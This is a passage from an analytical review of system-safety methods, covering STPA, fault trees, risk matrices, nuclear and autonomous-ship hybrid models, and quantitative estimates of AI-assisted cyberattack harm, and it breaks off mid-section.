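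One addition concerns ice on the rotor blades. If one of the two main generators fails, the crew needs a third, driven by an auxiliary power unit, to run the de-icing system. Sikorsky's report listed chafing that could stop this unit from starting. The STPA team also asked why a crew might leave a working unit switched off. For example, the crew might acknowledge the generator warning in clear air, when de-icing isn't needed, and then not think of the third generator when ice forms later.

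Another addition concerns a helicopter running on its batteries alone. The manuals included instructions to land as soon as possible and disconnect unnecessary equipment, but didn't specify which equipment to disconnect or how much power each item used. The problem involves no broken part and is cheap to fix. The team recommended adding a ranked list to the manual.

These findings are useful, but they don't show how much better STPA is than the official method. The STPA team closely examined a small part of the aircraft after Sikorsky had assessed all of it. Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in focus rules out a one-to-one comparison, and they don't report how long either analysis took.

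In 2019 Leveson added that STPA had found "realistic and relatively likely scenarios" for every failure the official assessment dismissed as improbable. Neither work estimates how often the scenarios would occur. The scenarios show that Sikorsky's reasons for "improbable" were incomplete, but not that the rating was wrong, because a realistic scenario can still be rare.

The two accounts also differ on what Sikorsky got wrong. Leveson's article says the assessors gave a low likelihood to several losses, including the loss of communications. The 2016 paper says they classed these losses as "marginal", a grade of severity. Both cite the same counterexample from 1994, when American F-15 pilots shot down Black Hawks by mistake, killing everyone on board. Investigators named lost communication as an important cause. The case mainly shows that the severity of a failure depends on the situation.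 A lost radio is a nuisance on most flights but can be fatal when fighter pilots are trying to identify the aircraft.

### The vessel that hit a submarine

Abrecht (2016) made a similar comparison in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis Applied to an Offshore Supply Vessel*, a master's thesis that Leveson supervised. He studied Navy escort vessels with dynamic positioning, a computer system that can automatically hold a ship's position relative to another vessel. He identified 46 unsafe control actions and recommended 171 safety requirements.

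An independent team had already drawn a fault tree for collisions. In its automatic-mode branch, a fault sends the vessel off course, the vessel turns towards an object with probability 0.5, and the operator fails to prevent the collision with probability 0.015. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.0075, so about one such fault in 133 would end in a collision.

Abrecht thought the operator's figure could be much too low. The crew sets the thresholds at which alarms sound, and is supposed to change them as the distance to the escorted vessel changes. A busy crew might forget, and the alarm could then come too late. He suggested that the computer adjust the thresholds automatically.

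He presents this as a scenario that involves no failure and so falls outside the fault tree. But he also says the wrong thresholds do harm only if the operator later has to prevent a collision, and the tree already includes that event. Suppose crews forget on one escort in ten and then fail to prevent a collision half the time. The operator's average chance of failing becomes 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.015, or about 0.064, which is about four times the original figure. STPA gives analysts a reason to revise the figure, and they can then use the fault tree to calculate how much the revision matters.

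Leveson writes that the Navy relied on the official assessment, ignored the STPA and put a vessel into operation, and that within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine. She names neither vessel, but she probably means the collision on 18 August 2016 in the Strait of Juan de Fuca, off Washington State. The US Navy's *USS Louisiana Collision at Sea* (2016) announced that collision the next day. Navy Times' *Submarine Louisiana collision under investigation* (2016) identified the other vessel as the Eagleview and reported damage to both hulls.

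Her evidence that STPA had foreseen the accident is that the accident's cause "sounds like" one of the scenarios. She doesn't say which one or cite an investigation. Abrecht's scenarios covered most of the ways the crew or the computer could misdirect the vessel, so almost any collision would probably have resembled one of them. The general danger was also known. *Systems theoretic accident analysis of an offshore supply vessel collision*, another 2016 MIT thesis, examines a July 2014 collision between two supply vessels with dynamic positioning.

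A proper check may still be possible. Someone with access to the Navy's findings could compare them with the list in Abrecht's thesis, which was written without hindsight because the thesis is dated May 2016, three months before the collision.

### How a risk matrix can reverse a ranking

"Catastrophic but improbable" is an entry in a risk matrix, a table that combines a class of severity with a class of likelihood. Engineers use such tables far more casually than a full PRA. Leveson reproduces this one from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard:

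| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

On this table, the loss of flight information would be a medium risk. It would have been a high risk if the assessors had chosen "occasional" instead of "improbable".

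Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that standards had encouraged many organisations to adopt such tables, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions. One fault is that each class covers a wide range. Suppose "remote" means a chance between one in a million and one in 1,000, and "occasional" means between one in 1,000 and one in 100. Suppose also that a loss above $10 million is catastrophic and one between $100,000 and $1 million is marginal. Two hazards might then compare as follows:

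- A one in 100,000 chance of losing $20 million is a "serious" risk, with an expected loss of $200.
- A one in 200 chance of losing $800,000 is a "medium" risk, with an expected loss of $4,000.

The hazard with the lower rating has twenty times the expected loss. A manager who particularly fears catastrophes might still rank the other hazard first, but the table would give the same order whether that hazard's chance were one in 2,000 or one in 900,000. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which an earlier version of the military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

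Leveson also cites Cox's finding that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the more frequent hazards tend to be milder. This can happen even in a matrix with only two classes on each scale. Suppose that probability and damage both run from 0 to 1, that values above 0.5 count as high, and that the two add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard at 0.375 on both scales is rated low, and its expected damage is 0.375², or about 0.14. A hazard with probability 0.65 and damage 0.10 is rated medium because its probability is high, but its expected damage is only 0.065. Every hazard rated medium in this example has lower expected damage than every hazard rated low, so choosing the larger of two such risks at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

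Drawing on the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Leveson adds that people often judge an event unlikely because they can't easily think of a cause. A list of STPA scenarios would help by supplying causes, but it could also lead people to overestimate the likelihood, since every added scenario makes the event easier to imagine.

### Rating controls instead of likelihood

Leveson proposes two changes to the matrix. The first is to rate hazards, such as flying too close to the ground, instead of failures, such as a blank display. Stakeholders rank the losses they want to prevent, and each hazard's severity is based on the losses it can lead to. Analysts then don't have to trace thousands of component failures to their possible consequences, and the matrix also covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed.

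It also makes severity less useful for ranking. The Black Hawk STPA used only two hazards, loss of separation and loss of control, and either could destroy the aircraft. If both are rated catastrophic, the ranking depends entirely on the scale that replaces likelihood.

The second change replaces likelihood on that scale with the strength of the controls available against each cause. Leveson offers a possible ranking, with the strongest controls first:

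1. Designers can eliminate the cause, with high assurance that they have done so.
2. Designers can make the cause less common or keep it under control.
3. The system or its operators can detect the cause when it occurs and limit its effects.
4. Only training and procedures are available.

Early in a project, engineers would judge how strong the controls could be, then revise the ranks as they settled and tested the design.

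Her main example involves the pedals, which the pilots press to stop the main rotor from spinning the helicopter's body in the opposite direction. The unsafe control action is not pressing them far enough, which can make the pilots lose control and hit an obstacle or the ground. In one scenario, the pilots don't realise that they need more pedal. Leveson lists five possible reasons and suggests controls for each, but assigns no ranks. The ranks in the last column are the author's.

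| Why the crew doesn't realise | Suggested controls | Illustrative rank |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments malfunction in poor visibility | Redundancy and fault-tolerant design | 2 |
| Instruments work as intended but show too little | Better display design | 2 |
| Crew misunderstands how the aircraft will respond | Display design and training | 4, if only training is used |
| Crew is confused about the automation's current mode | System and feedback design | 2 |
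| Control feedback is wrong or insufficient | System and feedback design | 2 |

This is a better guide to action than the word "improbable". Redundancy helps mainly with the first reason, so an assessor who relied on it would see that four others still need attention. Seeing the 4 in the third row, the team would ask whether a better display could partly substitute for training. A reviewer can also check whether a control exists much more easily than whether a probability is right.

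Leveson does not explain how to combine the five ranks into one rating for the hazard. Their average is 2.4. If the team found ten more causes, all with rank 2 controls, the average would improve to 2.1, although the crew would have three times as many ways to go wrong. Using the weakest rank avoids this problem, but it gives a 4 to this hazard and to any other with even one cause that only training can address. Most hazards involving people may have such a cause.

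The ranks also omit how often each cause arises. Suppose pilots would become confused about the mode on one flight in 100, and good design prevents 99% of these cases, leaving one flight in 10,000. Suppose they would also misunderstand the aircraft's response on one flight in 10,000, and training prevents only half of these cases, leaving one in 20,000. Mode confusion is then twice as common, but a team following the ranks would work on the misunderstanding first because its control is weaker.

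Leveson says the four-step scale may be too simple. She would let analysts grade how well a control works within each step and give credit for training as a backup to design. Both changes would make the ranking more informative, but would require analysts to make more of the judgements about effectiveness that the simple scale avoids.

### A score for space exploration

Leveson and her colleagues had already built a more elaborate version for NASA, which wanted to include safety when comparing designs for future crewed exploration missions. Past missions provided little relevant data because the designs involved new technology and new hazards, such as nuclear power for spacecraft and surface rovers.

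The team listed hazards for each phase of a mission, such as launch and landing, and added general ones such as fire and loss of life support. For each hazard, it rated the worst possible loss to people, the mission and equipment. Experts then rated the cost and difficulty of mitigating the hazard as low, medium or high, and the potential effectiveness of the mitigation from 1 to 4. A program combined these ratings by weighted averages into an Overall Residual Safety-Risk Metric and ranked hundreds of designs.

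Such a score depends on its weights. Suppose two designs have these residual risks, with higher numbers being worse:

| | People | Mission | Equipment | Score with weights 50/30/20% | Score with weights 80/10/10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Design B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Design A is safer with the first set of weights and Design B with the second. Choosing the weights is partly an ethical decision, because it means deciding how much a crew's safety matters compared with the mission. But a program calculates the scores, so engineers could try many sets of weights and keep the designs that do well under all the reasonable ones.

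More fundamentally, the averages seem open to Leveson's own criticism of risk matrices. She objects that the matrices use ordinal scales, which rank things without measuring how far apart they are, so nobody can do sophisticated calculations with them. Her effectiveness scale also appears to be ordinal. Averaging it assumes that moving from 4 to 3 is worth as much as moving from 2 to 1, and nothing in her account supports that.

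She and her colleagues also built a score for new air traffic control tools, which seems a better use of the idea. NASA wanted to know whether the tools would make an already safe system worse. Analysts rated each proposed feature by how much it might reduce safety margins, weaken controllers' awareness of the traffic, change the skills they needed, or interfere with existing safeguards. They still had to weight the ratings, but they were comparing changes with a system whose safety was well established. A feature that scored badly on several counts deserved a closer look, whatever the weights.

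### Likelihood under another name

Leveson titles her section on the scale "Translating Strength of Controls into Likelihood", so she doesn't claim to have eliminated likelihood. A thesis she supervised, *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), uses similar ideas to build an alternative to the military matrix and describes its measure of mitigation effectiveness as "a proxy for probability". *Leveraging STPA to Create an Improved Risk Matrix* (Yoo and Gregorian, 2021) presents Army-funded work with the same aim.

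Leveson acknowledges that she is assuming her proxy tracks likelihood, and the proxy is useful only if it does. She argues that this is better than assuming past hardware failure rates will continue while either leaving out all other causes or making up probabilities for them "out of thin air". She also considers it better than assuming that rigorous development eliminates risk.

This argument is persuasive against the Black Hawk entry as she describes it, since an assessor who looked for a control against each cause would have learned more than one who counted redundant displays. It is less persuasive against a careful risk analyst, who would include the other causes with wide ranges of uncertainty. An analyst who ranks causes by controls alone also implicitly assumes that they are equally common, and has no way to record a belief that one is a hundred times more common than another.

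Analysts can rank scenarios without using likelihood or control strength. Puisa et al. (2019), in *Development of functional safety requirements for DP driven servicing of wind turbines*, ranked the requirements from an STPA by how many hazardous scenarios each one guards against. This method favours fixes that solve several problems at once, but the count depends on how finely the analysts divide the scenarios. For example, splitting one scenario into three triples its weight without making an accident any more likely.

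Leveson reports no test of whether her control rankings predict accidents or whether two teams would assign the same ranks. The helicopter and vessel comparisons examine the scenarios STPA finds, and they come from Leveson, her students and their collaborators. A few tests of STPA are more independent, but they also examine what it finds. Researchers could test the rankings on systems already in service. Using only the original design documents, one group would rank the hazards by controls and another by estimated likelihood, and the researchers would then check which hazards had led to incidents. Near misses would provide enough cases for a fleet of helicopters, but not for a spacecraft that flies once.

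## Methods that add numbers to STPA in nuclear plants and on autonomous ships

Some engineers want both STPA's scenarios and a probability. Nuclear analysts put unsafe control actions into fault trees alongside pump and valve failures. Researchers working on autonomous ships turn STPA scenarios into a network of causes that the ship's computer can update during a voyage. These methods keep likelihood, whereas Leveson's scale replaces it with the strength of the controls. But several of them use STPA only to find events, without estimating how likely they are.

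### Unsafe control actions in a fault tree

Nuclear plants are replacing ageing analogue controls with digital ones, and research for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) concluded that no single existing method covers all the hazards this creates. Sandia National Laboratories and EPRI responded with HAZCADS (Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems), which combines STPA with fault trees.

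An analyst using HAZCADS lists the unsafe control actions and adds them to the system's fault tree. Software then finds the tree's cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the accident at the top. *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with STPA-Informed Fault Trees* describes how analysts sort these cut sets by whether they contain physical events, digital events or both. For the pressure vessel with two relief valves, the groups would include:

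- physical: both valves stick;
- mixed: one valve sticks and the computer does not command the other to open;
- digital: the computer does not command either valve to open.

A fault tree of the hardware would contain only the physical combination. An attacker who took over the computer could cause the digital combination without touching a valve, so the sorting helps engineers decide where to protect against cyberattacks. The sorting doesn't require a probability for any of the unsafe commands.

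Idaho National Laboratory developed a related method for systems that contain many copies of the same equipment. Bao, Shorthill and Zhang (2020), in *Redundancy-guided System-theoretic Hazard and Reliability Analysis of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, call it RESHA and divide it into seven steps:

1. Draw the system's hardware and the connections between its parts.
2. Build a fault tree of the hardware failures.
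3. Use STPA to find unsafe control actions at each level of redundancy, from whole divisions of the system down to single processors.
4. Add to the tree the unsafe control actions that could cause the event at the top.
5. Wherever several copies could make the same mistake, add an event in which they all make it together.
6. Find the cut sets, and look for any single event that disables the whole system.
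7. Search for the hidden faults behind the worst events and the conditions that trigger them.

Bao and colleagues tried RESHA on a four-division system that trips a reactor, meaning that it shuts the reactor down quickly by inserting the control rods. The event at the top of the tree was the reactor's failure to trip when needed. They included missing and late trip commands in the tree because either could cause this failure, and left out unnecessary commands because those would shut the reactor down.

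On its own, the main protection system had 13 single points of failure, all of them common-cause failures. Five were hardware failures. The other eight involved software. The trip signal passed through four kinds of processor, and for each kind, all the processors might send no command or all might send it too late.

These eight events come more from an assumption than from STPA. Bao and colleagues assumed that parts with the same function were identical and ran the same software, so step 5 produced a shared failure for each kind of part. The words "missing" and "late" came from STPA's set phrases, but an analyst could have added "the software sends no trip signal" to an ordinary fault tree without STPA. The more distinctive STPA question, what might make a processor act wrongly, comes in step 7, after the tree is finished.

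The plant also had a separate automatic system, and operators could trip the reactor from the main control room or a reserve shutdown room. Adding these backups changed the smallest cut sets as follows:

| Equipment in the model | Fewest events that prevent a trip | Number of such combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection system | 1 | 13 |
| With the separate automatic system | 2 | 52 |
| With the operators in both rooms as well | 4 | 468 |

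The last number is exactly nine times the one above it, and the counts of larger combinations also grow exactly ninefold. We would expect this if each room could fail in three ways and shared no cause of failure with the other room or with the automatic systems. Nothing in this model therefore appears able to disable the automatic systems and mislead the operators at the same time, which is roughly what a single false reading did on the 737 MAX.

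This demonstration was deliberately simplified, and a study of a real plant could add such links. In the 2022 financial year, Idaho National Laboratory extended its framework to trace software failures through the feedback that controllers receive. An unsafe command often starts with bad information, and a list of commands alone gives the analyst no obvious place to record it.

### Where the probability comes from

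RESHA lists events without their probabilities. Bao and colleagues calculated a probability with a companion method, BAHAMAS, which combines operating experience with human reliability analysis. They reasoned that software fails because somebody made a mistake while specifying or writing it, so an analyst can estimate the chance of a fault from the chance of such mistakes.

Their example was the processors that compare the reactor's readings with the trip limits. They wanted the chance that these processors would send no trip command when the reactor needed one. The calculation went like this:

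1. **Start from the record of similar software.** Nuclear safety software had responded to 4,457 demands without a failure. Bao and colleagues began with a broad estimate whose most likely value was 1 in 10,000, then updated it with this record. The average became 0.000204.
2. **Estimate the chance that such software contains a fault.** They used THERP (the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), an early nuclear method for estimating human error. It gave a 0.0003 chance of an error in the requirements and 0.0023 in development. Combining these errors across the parts of a processor gave a 0.0103 chance of a fault.
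3. **Work out how often a fault causes a failure.** Dividing 0.000204 by 0.0103 gives about 0.02.
4. **Repeat the fault estimate for the particular processor.** This gave 0.0094. Multiplying by 0.02 gives a failure probability of 0.000187 per demand.
5. **Find the share that affects every copy.** They assumed a beta factor of 5%, which gives 0.0000093, or about one shared failure in 107,000 demands.

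The estimates of human error have little influence on this answer. If THERP made every error look ten times less likely than it really was, correcting it would multiply the fault probabilities in steps 2 and 4 by about ten and divide the result of step 3 by about ten, so the final answer would hardly change. This makes the choice of human error method less important, as Bao and colleagues intended, but the final figure is then essentially the operating record multiplied by the ratio between the two fault estimates. The researchers had no actual program to examine, so they assumed one developed to the same quality as the software in the record. The ratio came out at 0.92, so the calculation provides almost no information about this particular program.

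The beta factor, the share of failures that affect every copy, changes the result much more. Bao and colleagues used 5%, the top of a published range of 0.1% to 5% for well-engineered safety systems, with 25% for poorly engineered ones. But they also assumed that every division ran identical software. If the requirements omitted a dangerous condition, every copy would presumably miss it. Some faults might depend on small differences in timing or sensor readings and affect only one copy, so the beta factor need not be 100%. At 100%, the probability of a shared failure would be 0.000187, twenty times their result.

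Bao and colleagues observe that their results fit well with the strictest integrity level in IEC 61508. This is weak confirmation, because they had used that level to choose their starting estimate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of shared failures is below 0.0000093 per demand would take about 320,000 demands without one, and the record contains 4,457. Bao and colleagues say that they have still to verify the results and treat their uncertainty.

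According to Bao and colleagues, the NRC has proposed two ways for designers to eliminate shared software failures without estimating a probability. They can use different technology or programs in the backup, or test every possible combination of inputs and internal states. Complete testing is practical only for very simple devices, and different programs cost more. Idaho National Laboratory has also worked on estimating shared software failures from limited data. It intends its framework to help the NRC and the industry formalise how they license such systems.

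### An operator who reads the same sensor

STPA can make a rough probability more useful by showing how the parts of a system depend on each other. Suppose a reactor's automatic system can fail to command a trip for two reasons. According to good test records, a sensor fault prevents the command 0.01% of the times the reactor needs to trip. A requirements flaw might also prevent it, and experts can say only that the probability is between 0.001% and 0.1%. If the automatic system fails, an operator should trip the reactor by hand, but 5% of the time the operator doesn't.

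An analyst who assumes the operator has separate information adds the likelihoods of the sensor fault and the requirements flaw, then multiplies the sum by 0.05. If STPA shows that the operator's display takes its reading from the same sensor, a sensor fault leaves the operator without a correct reading too, so the analyst multiplies only the likelihood of the requirements flaw by 0.05.

| Failures to trip per million demands | Flaw at 0.00001 | Flaw at 0.001 |
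|---|---|---|
| Operator has a separate sensor | 5.5 | 55 |
| Operator reads the same sensor | about 100 | 150 |

Discovering the shared sensor raises the low end of the estimate by a factor of 18 and the high end by a factor of almost three. It also makes the estimate less uncertain, because most of the risk now comes from the fault with good records. The high end was originally ten times the low end, but with the shared sensor it is only about 50% higher.

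The calculation can also help the plant's engineers choose between two fixes. Giving the operator a separate sensor lowers the figure to between 5.5 and 55 per million, while removing the requirements flaw completely but leaving the sensor shared lowers it only to 100 per million. The separate sensor is better at every value the experts consider plausible.

This result depends on the upper limit of 0.001 on the flaw's probability. If the flaw could be more likely than about 0.002, removing it might be the better fix. The result also depends on having found all the important links. If the operator's instructions came from the same mistaken requirement, the operator would see no reason to trip the reactor either. With the shared sensor, there would then be between 110 and 1,100 failures per million, and the experts' guess would again matter most.

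Engineers could also find the shared sensor by tracing the wiring, but STPA prompts them to look for it. Once they have found it, the fault tree shows how much it matters.

### A network of causes for an unmanned ship

A ship's risk changes with the traffic and the weather, so an average calculated before the voyage has limited use. In *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, Utne, Rokseth and colleagues propose a model that the ship could update as it sails. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each effect has a table giving the probability of each of its possible states for every combination of its causes.

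Their example is an unmanned ship with a human supervisor on shore. The ship's guidance system follows a planned route and changes it to avoid obstacles. The hazard is that the ship does not keep a safe distance from them. STPA identified four unsafe control actions:

- the guidance system chooses a new route that brings an obstacle into the ship's safety zone;
- it chooses a safe route, but the ship does not follow it;
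- it does not change the route when it should;
- it changes the route too late.

Utne and colleagues built the network only for the dangerous new route. They found seven scenarios that could lead to it. In one, the ship misidentifies an iceberg as a cargo ship and plans its route as if the iceberg will steer away. In another, it detects only some of several nearby vessels and turns towards one it missed. They made each scenario a node in the middle of the network, with its causes as inputs.

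| Part of the network | Examples | Possible states |
|---|---|---|
| 17 inputs | Traffic density, visibility, reliability of obstacle detection | Low, medium or high |
| 7 nodes from the scenarios | Classification of the obstacle | Correct, wrong or none |
| Unsafe control action | New route brings an obstacle into the safety zone | Yes or no |
| Output | Ship does not keep a safe distance | Yes or no |

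The STPA results also determined the arrows. Mistaking an iceberg for a ship is dangerous because the system will then wrongly predict how the obstacle will move. Utne and colleagues therefore connected classification to prediction, and prediction to the unsafe control action. Weather is an input to four of the seven scenario nodes, so a storm can worsen several of them at once. Multiplying separate averages would leave out this connection, as it left out the effect of cost-cutting in the Bhopal example.

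They suggested states for the nodes but did not fill in any probabilities. Suppose, for example, that visibility is poor 10% of the time, and that the ship misclassifies 5% of obstacles in poor visibility and 0.1% otherwise. Its average chance of misclassifying an obstacle is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 0.6%. When a sensor detects fog, the estimate rises to 5%, and the ship can slow down or ask its supervisor for help.

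Filling in the whole network would be much harder. The node for how early the ship detects an obstacle has four inputs with three states each, which makes 81 combinations. Each combination needs probabilities that detection is early, late or too late. The node for predicting an obstacle's movements has six inputs, whose states combine in 972 ways even before counting the effects of other scenarios. Few ships have sailed without a crew, so experts would have to estimate many of these probabilities.

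Utne and colleagues would take the rest from sensors and past records. Their model also leaves the software largely unexamined, giving the reliability of obstacle detection a single rating of low, medium or high. They say a more detailed model could monitor the signals from each sensor but would need more computation. *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA to Develop a Bayesian Network-Based Software Risk* presents a framework that examines a ship's software more closely by adding an analysis of how it can fail and the effects of failure.

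### From risk estimates to steering decisions

Later researchers connected such networks to the ship's controls. *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (2022) describes a controller that weighs risk against operating cost. In a case study, the controller could change the ship's speed, its control mode and which machinery was running. *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships* adds an electronic chart to give the controller accurate information about the surroundings. *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* (2023) proposes a way to turn the results of a qualitative risk analysis directly into a numerical problem that a ship's computer can solve.

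The 2022 paper reports that the controller chose the optimum machinery, mode and speed, but that choice is optimal only according to the model's own probabilities and costs. If the network underestimates the probability of a collision by a factor of ten, the option with the lowest calculated cost will carry too much risk. The controller's choice may still be better than sailing at a fixed speed if the model correctly identifies which conditions are more dangerous.

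A table helps to distinguish the methods that put numbers on STPA's findings from those that only use STPA to find events:

| Method | What STPA contributes | Probabilities of those events |
|---|---|---|
| HAZCADS, when used to sort cut sets | Unsafe control actions in a fault tree | None needed |
| RESHA | Unsafe control actions, including ones shared by several copies | None |
| RESHA with BAHAMAS | The same | Calculated from operating records, human error estimates and a beta factor |
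| Network by Utne and colleagues | Scenarios, causes and the links between them | To be supplied from sensors, records and experts |
| Ship controller of 2022 | The basis for a network | Used to calculate a risk measure for the controller |

Utne and colleagues did not validate their example or test how sensitive it was to its inputs, because they wanted only to show how to build a network from STPA. But a ship network should be easier to check than the reactor calculation, because obstacles enter a ship's safety zone far more often than ships collide. If the model gives a 1% chance of an obstacle entering the zone on each of 1,000 separate occasions, it should happen about ten times, and 50 cases would show that the model greatly underestimates the risk. A few ships could provide this evidence within a reasonable time, though it would be of little use for checking rare combinations such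 as a sensor fault in heavy traffic.

### Causes that drop out of the calculation

The main objection to all these hybrids is that they may discard what STPA was supposed to add. Iqbal, Buhnova and Cioroaica (2023) write in *Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* that calculating an accident's probability requires analysts to exclude important causes that are not random or have no probability data.

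An analyst can always express a degree of belief, as the experts did for the requirements flaw, so "requires" is too strong. But analysts do leave out causes that are hard to model, as happened in the reactor study. The processors had 11 trip limits, and each could be right, too high or too low, which makes 3¹¹, or 177,147, possible combinations. Bao and colleagues argued that wrong limits would hardly ever stop the processors from sending a command. The reactor's readings are closely linked, so if one limit were wrong, another would normally cause a trip. They therefore treated wrong limits as negligible in their calculation.

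That is reasonable for a missing command. But they also thought wrong limits were considerably more likely to cause a late command, and they did not calculate the probability of one. Their fault tree had identified both missing and late commands as single points of failure for the main protection system. Someone who read only the finished calculation would see a number for the missing command and might forget about the late one. The study also left out maintenance work and equipment that staff had bypassed, although safeguards that were out of service played a large part at Bhopal.

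One reply is to include such causes with a wide probability range. For the trip limits, Bao and colleagues suggest a simpler model in which the limits are all correct, all too high or all too low. Experts could give each case a rough probability, which would be crude but less misleading than leaving out the late command. Very wide ranges can make a total almost useless, as when the operator's instructions contained the same flaw as the software, but they at least show engineers what to investigate.

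An analyst can also learn something without estimating how likely the flaw is. In the trip example, the analyst can set the probability of the requirements flaw to 1, so that the automatic system always fails. The reactor then fails to trip 5% of the time if the flaw does not affect the operator, and every time if it does. This test shows how much the design relies on the operator and gives the engineers a strong reason to check that the operator's instructions come from an independent source.

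At least for flaws that are cheap to correct, the best reply is to keep a binding requirement for every scenario, whether or not the scenario has a number. The engineers could require a separate sensor for the operator's display, and a second person to check the trip limits after every change. The probability model would assume that these requirements are met, much as Youngblood and Dezfuli treat a failure rate as something people must achieve and maintain. If an inspector found that nobody was checking the limits, the analysts would have to revise the model.

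This becomes difficult when STPA produces hundreds of requirements. In *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied electric air taxis that take off and land vertically, using flights between London Heliport and Silverstone Aerodrome as their example. They found 317 unsafe control actions and ranked them by the severity of the possible loss, the controller's position in the hierarchy and scores from experts. They did not calculate the probability of an accident, though likelihood was one of the five factors the experts scored.

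They then looked for the causes of the 110 highest-ranked actions and derived 432 requirements. After removing duplicates and ranking again, they had 124 high-priority requirements, 56 of which filled gaps in existing aviation rules, policies or procedures. This result is useful to a regulator and suggests that STPA can influence safety rules without a probability model.

But the ranking also meant that the team did not search for the causes of the other 207 unsafe control actions. Elizebeth and colleagues stress that they rank requirements to decide which to implement first, not to ignore the rest. But if experts wrongly give an action a low score, the team may never find the scenario that would have changed their minds. A team short of time can therefore miss scenarios even if it calculates no probabilities.

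## Quantitative models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Developers of the most advanced AI systems mostly manage severe risks with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they commit to added safeguards. These thresholds are based on what a system can do, not on how much harm people are likely to do with it. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and their collaborators published a method for estimating that harm.

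*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that borrows fault trees, event trees and expert judgement from PRA. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate how much AI adds to the annual damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. Little other work of this kind exists. The workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists the methodology paper among the few publications that form the field's foundation.

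### One ransomware scenario

The analysts start by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, which they cut to nine, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a state's top cyber unit stealing missile designs. In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through an unpatched flaw in a web application, copy the company's data, encrypt its systems and demand a ransom, which averages about $100,000. The annual harm is then:

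groups × attempts per group per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The analysts first estimate each part for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. To count the groups, Murray and colleagues assumed that there were 700 active "affiliates", crews that rent their ransomware from a larger gang, and that about 200 of these were the right size. They assumed that 40% of those 200 attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten groups. Lower and higher fractions gave a range of 1 to 40.

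Two methods gave different estimates of how many attacks a group could attempt in a year. A calculation based on the working time per attack gave about 150, while the record of past attacks suggested 350. The final estimate was 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

To estimate the chance of success, the study used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. An attack succeeds only if every tactic in the scenario succeeds, as in a fault tree's AND gate. The figures in the baseline column below come from the study, but the figures with AI are illustrative.

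| Input | Baseline | With AI (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 15 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 300 |
| Get into the network | 60% | 75% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 65% |
| Gain higher access rights | 70% | 75% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 70% |
| Encrypt the company's systems | 80% | 85% |
| Get the ransom paid | 30% | 30% |
| **Attempts that earn a ransom** | **3.3%** | **6.5%** |
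| **Ransoms paid per year** | **66** | **294** |

No input rises by more than half, but the number of ransoms rises to about four and a half times its original level. At $100,000 each, total payments rise from $6.6 million to $29 million a year, excluding victims' recovery costs. The table omits tactics that already succeed at least 85% of the time. Including them would lower both totals somewhat.

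Each input is a range. Monte Carlo simulation, the repeated sampling that NASA's training slides describe, turns these ranges into a spread of possible annual losses. The ranges for groups and attempts alone allow from 75 to 20,000 attempts a year, though few samples fall near either extreme.

In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that the best AI available in October 2025 raised the expected annual loss. In the ransomware scenario, a few very high results pulled the average loss with AI above at least three quarters of the simulated results. Similarly, if eight experts think AI would double losses and a ninth thinks it would multiply them by 50, their average estimate is a more than sevenfold increase.

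The result is also an expected loss, the kind of figure Kaplan and Garrick objected to. The experts gave ranges for the average damage but did not estimate the chance of an exceptionally bad attack. Murray and colleagues accept that this probably understates the risk where rare disasters cause much of the damage, and they want analysts to model such disasters separately.

### Turning test scores into probabilities

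No one has a record of what criminals achieve with an AI system of a given ability, so the analysts asked experts to estimate it from two sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws found through bug bounty programmes, which pay people to report them.

The experts answered questions of the form "If this is the hardest task an AI system can solve, how likely is it that a group with full access to the system would get into the network?" They were to assume that the system solved that task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten. In an earlier 2025 study, Murray and others had tried this with Cybench and a single input.

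For the ransomware scenario, the organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated ten inputs at five levels of difficulty. For each of the 50 combinations, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by people with a strong record of forecasting, and revised their answers privately.

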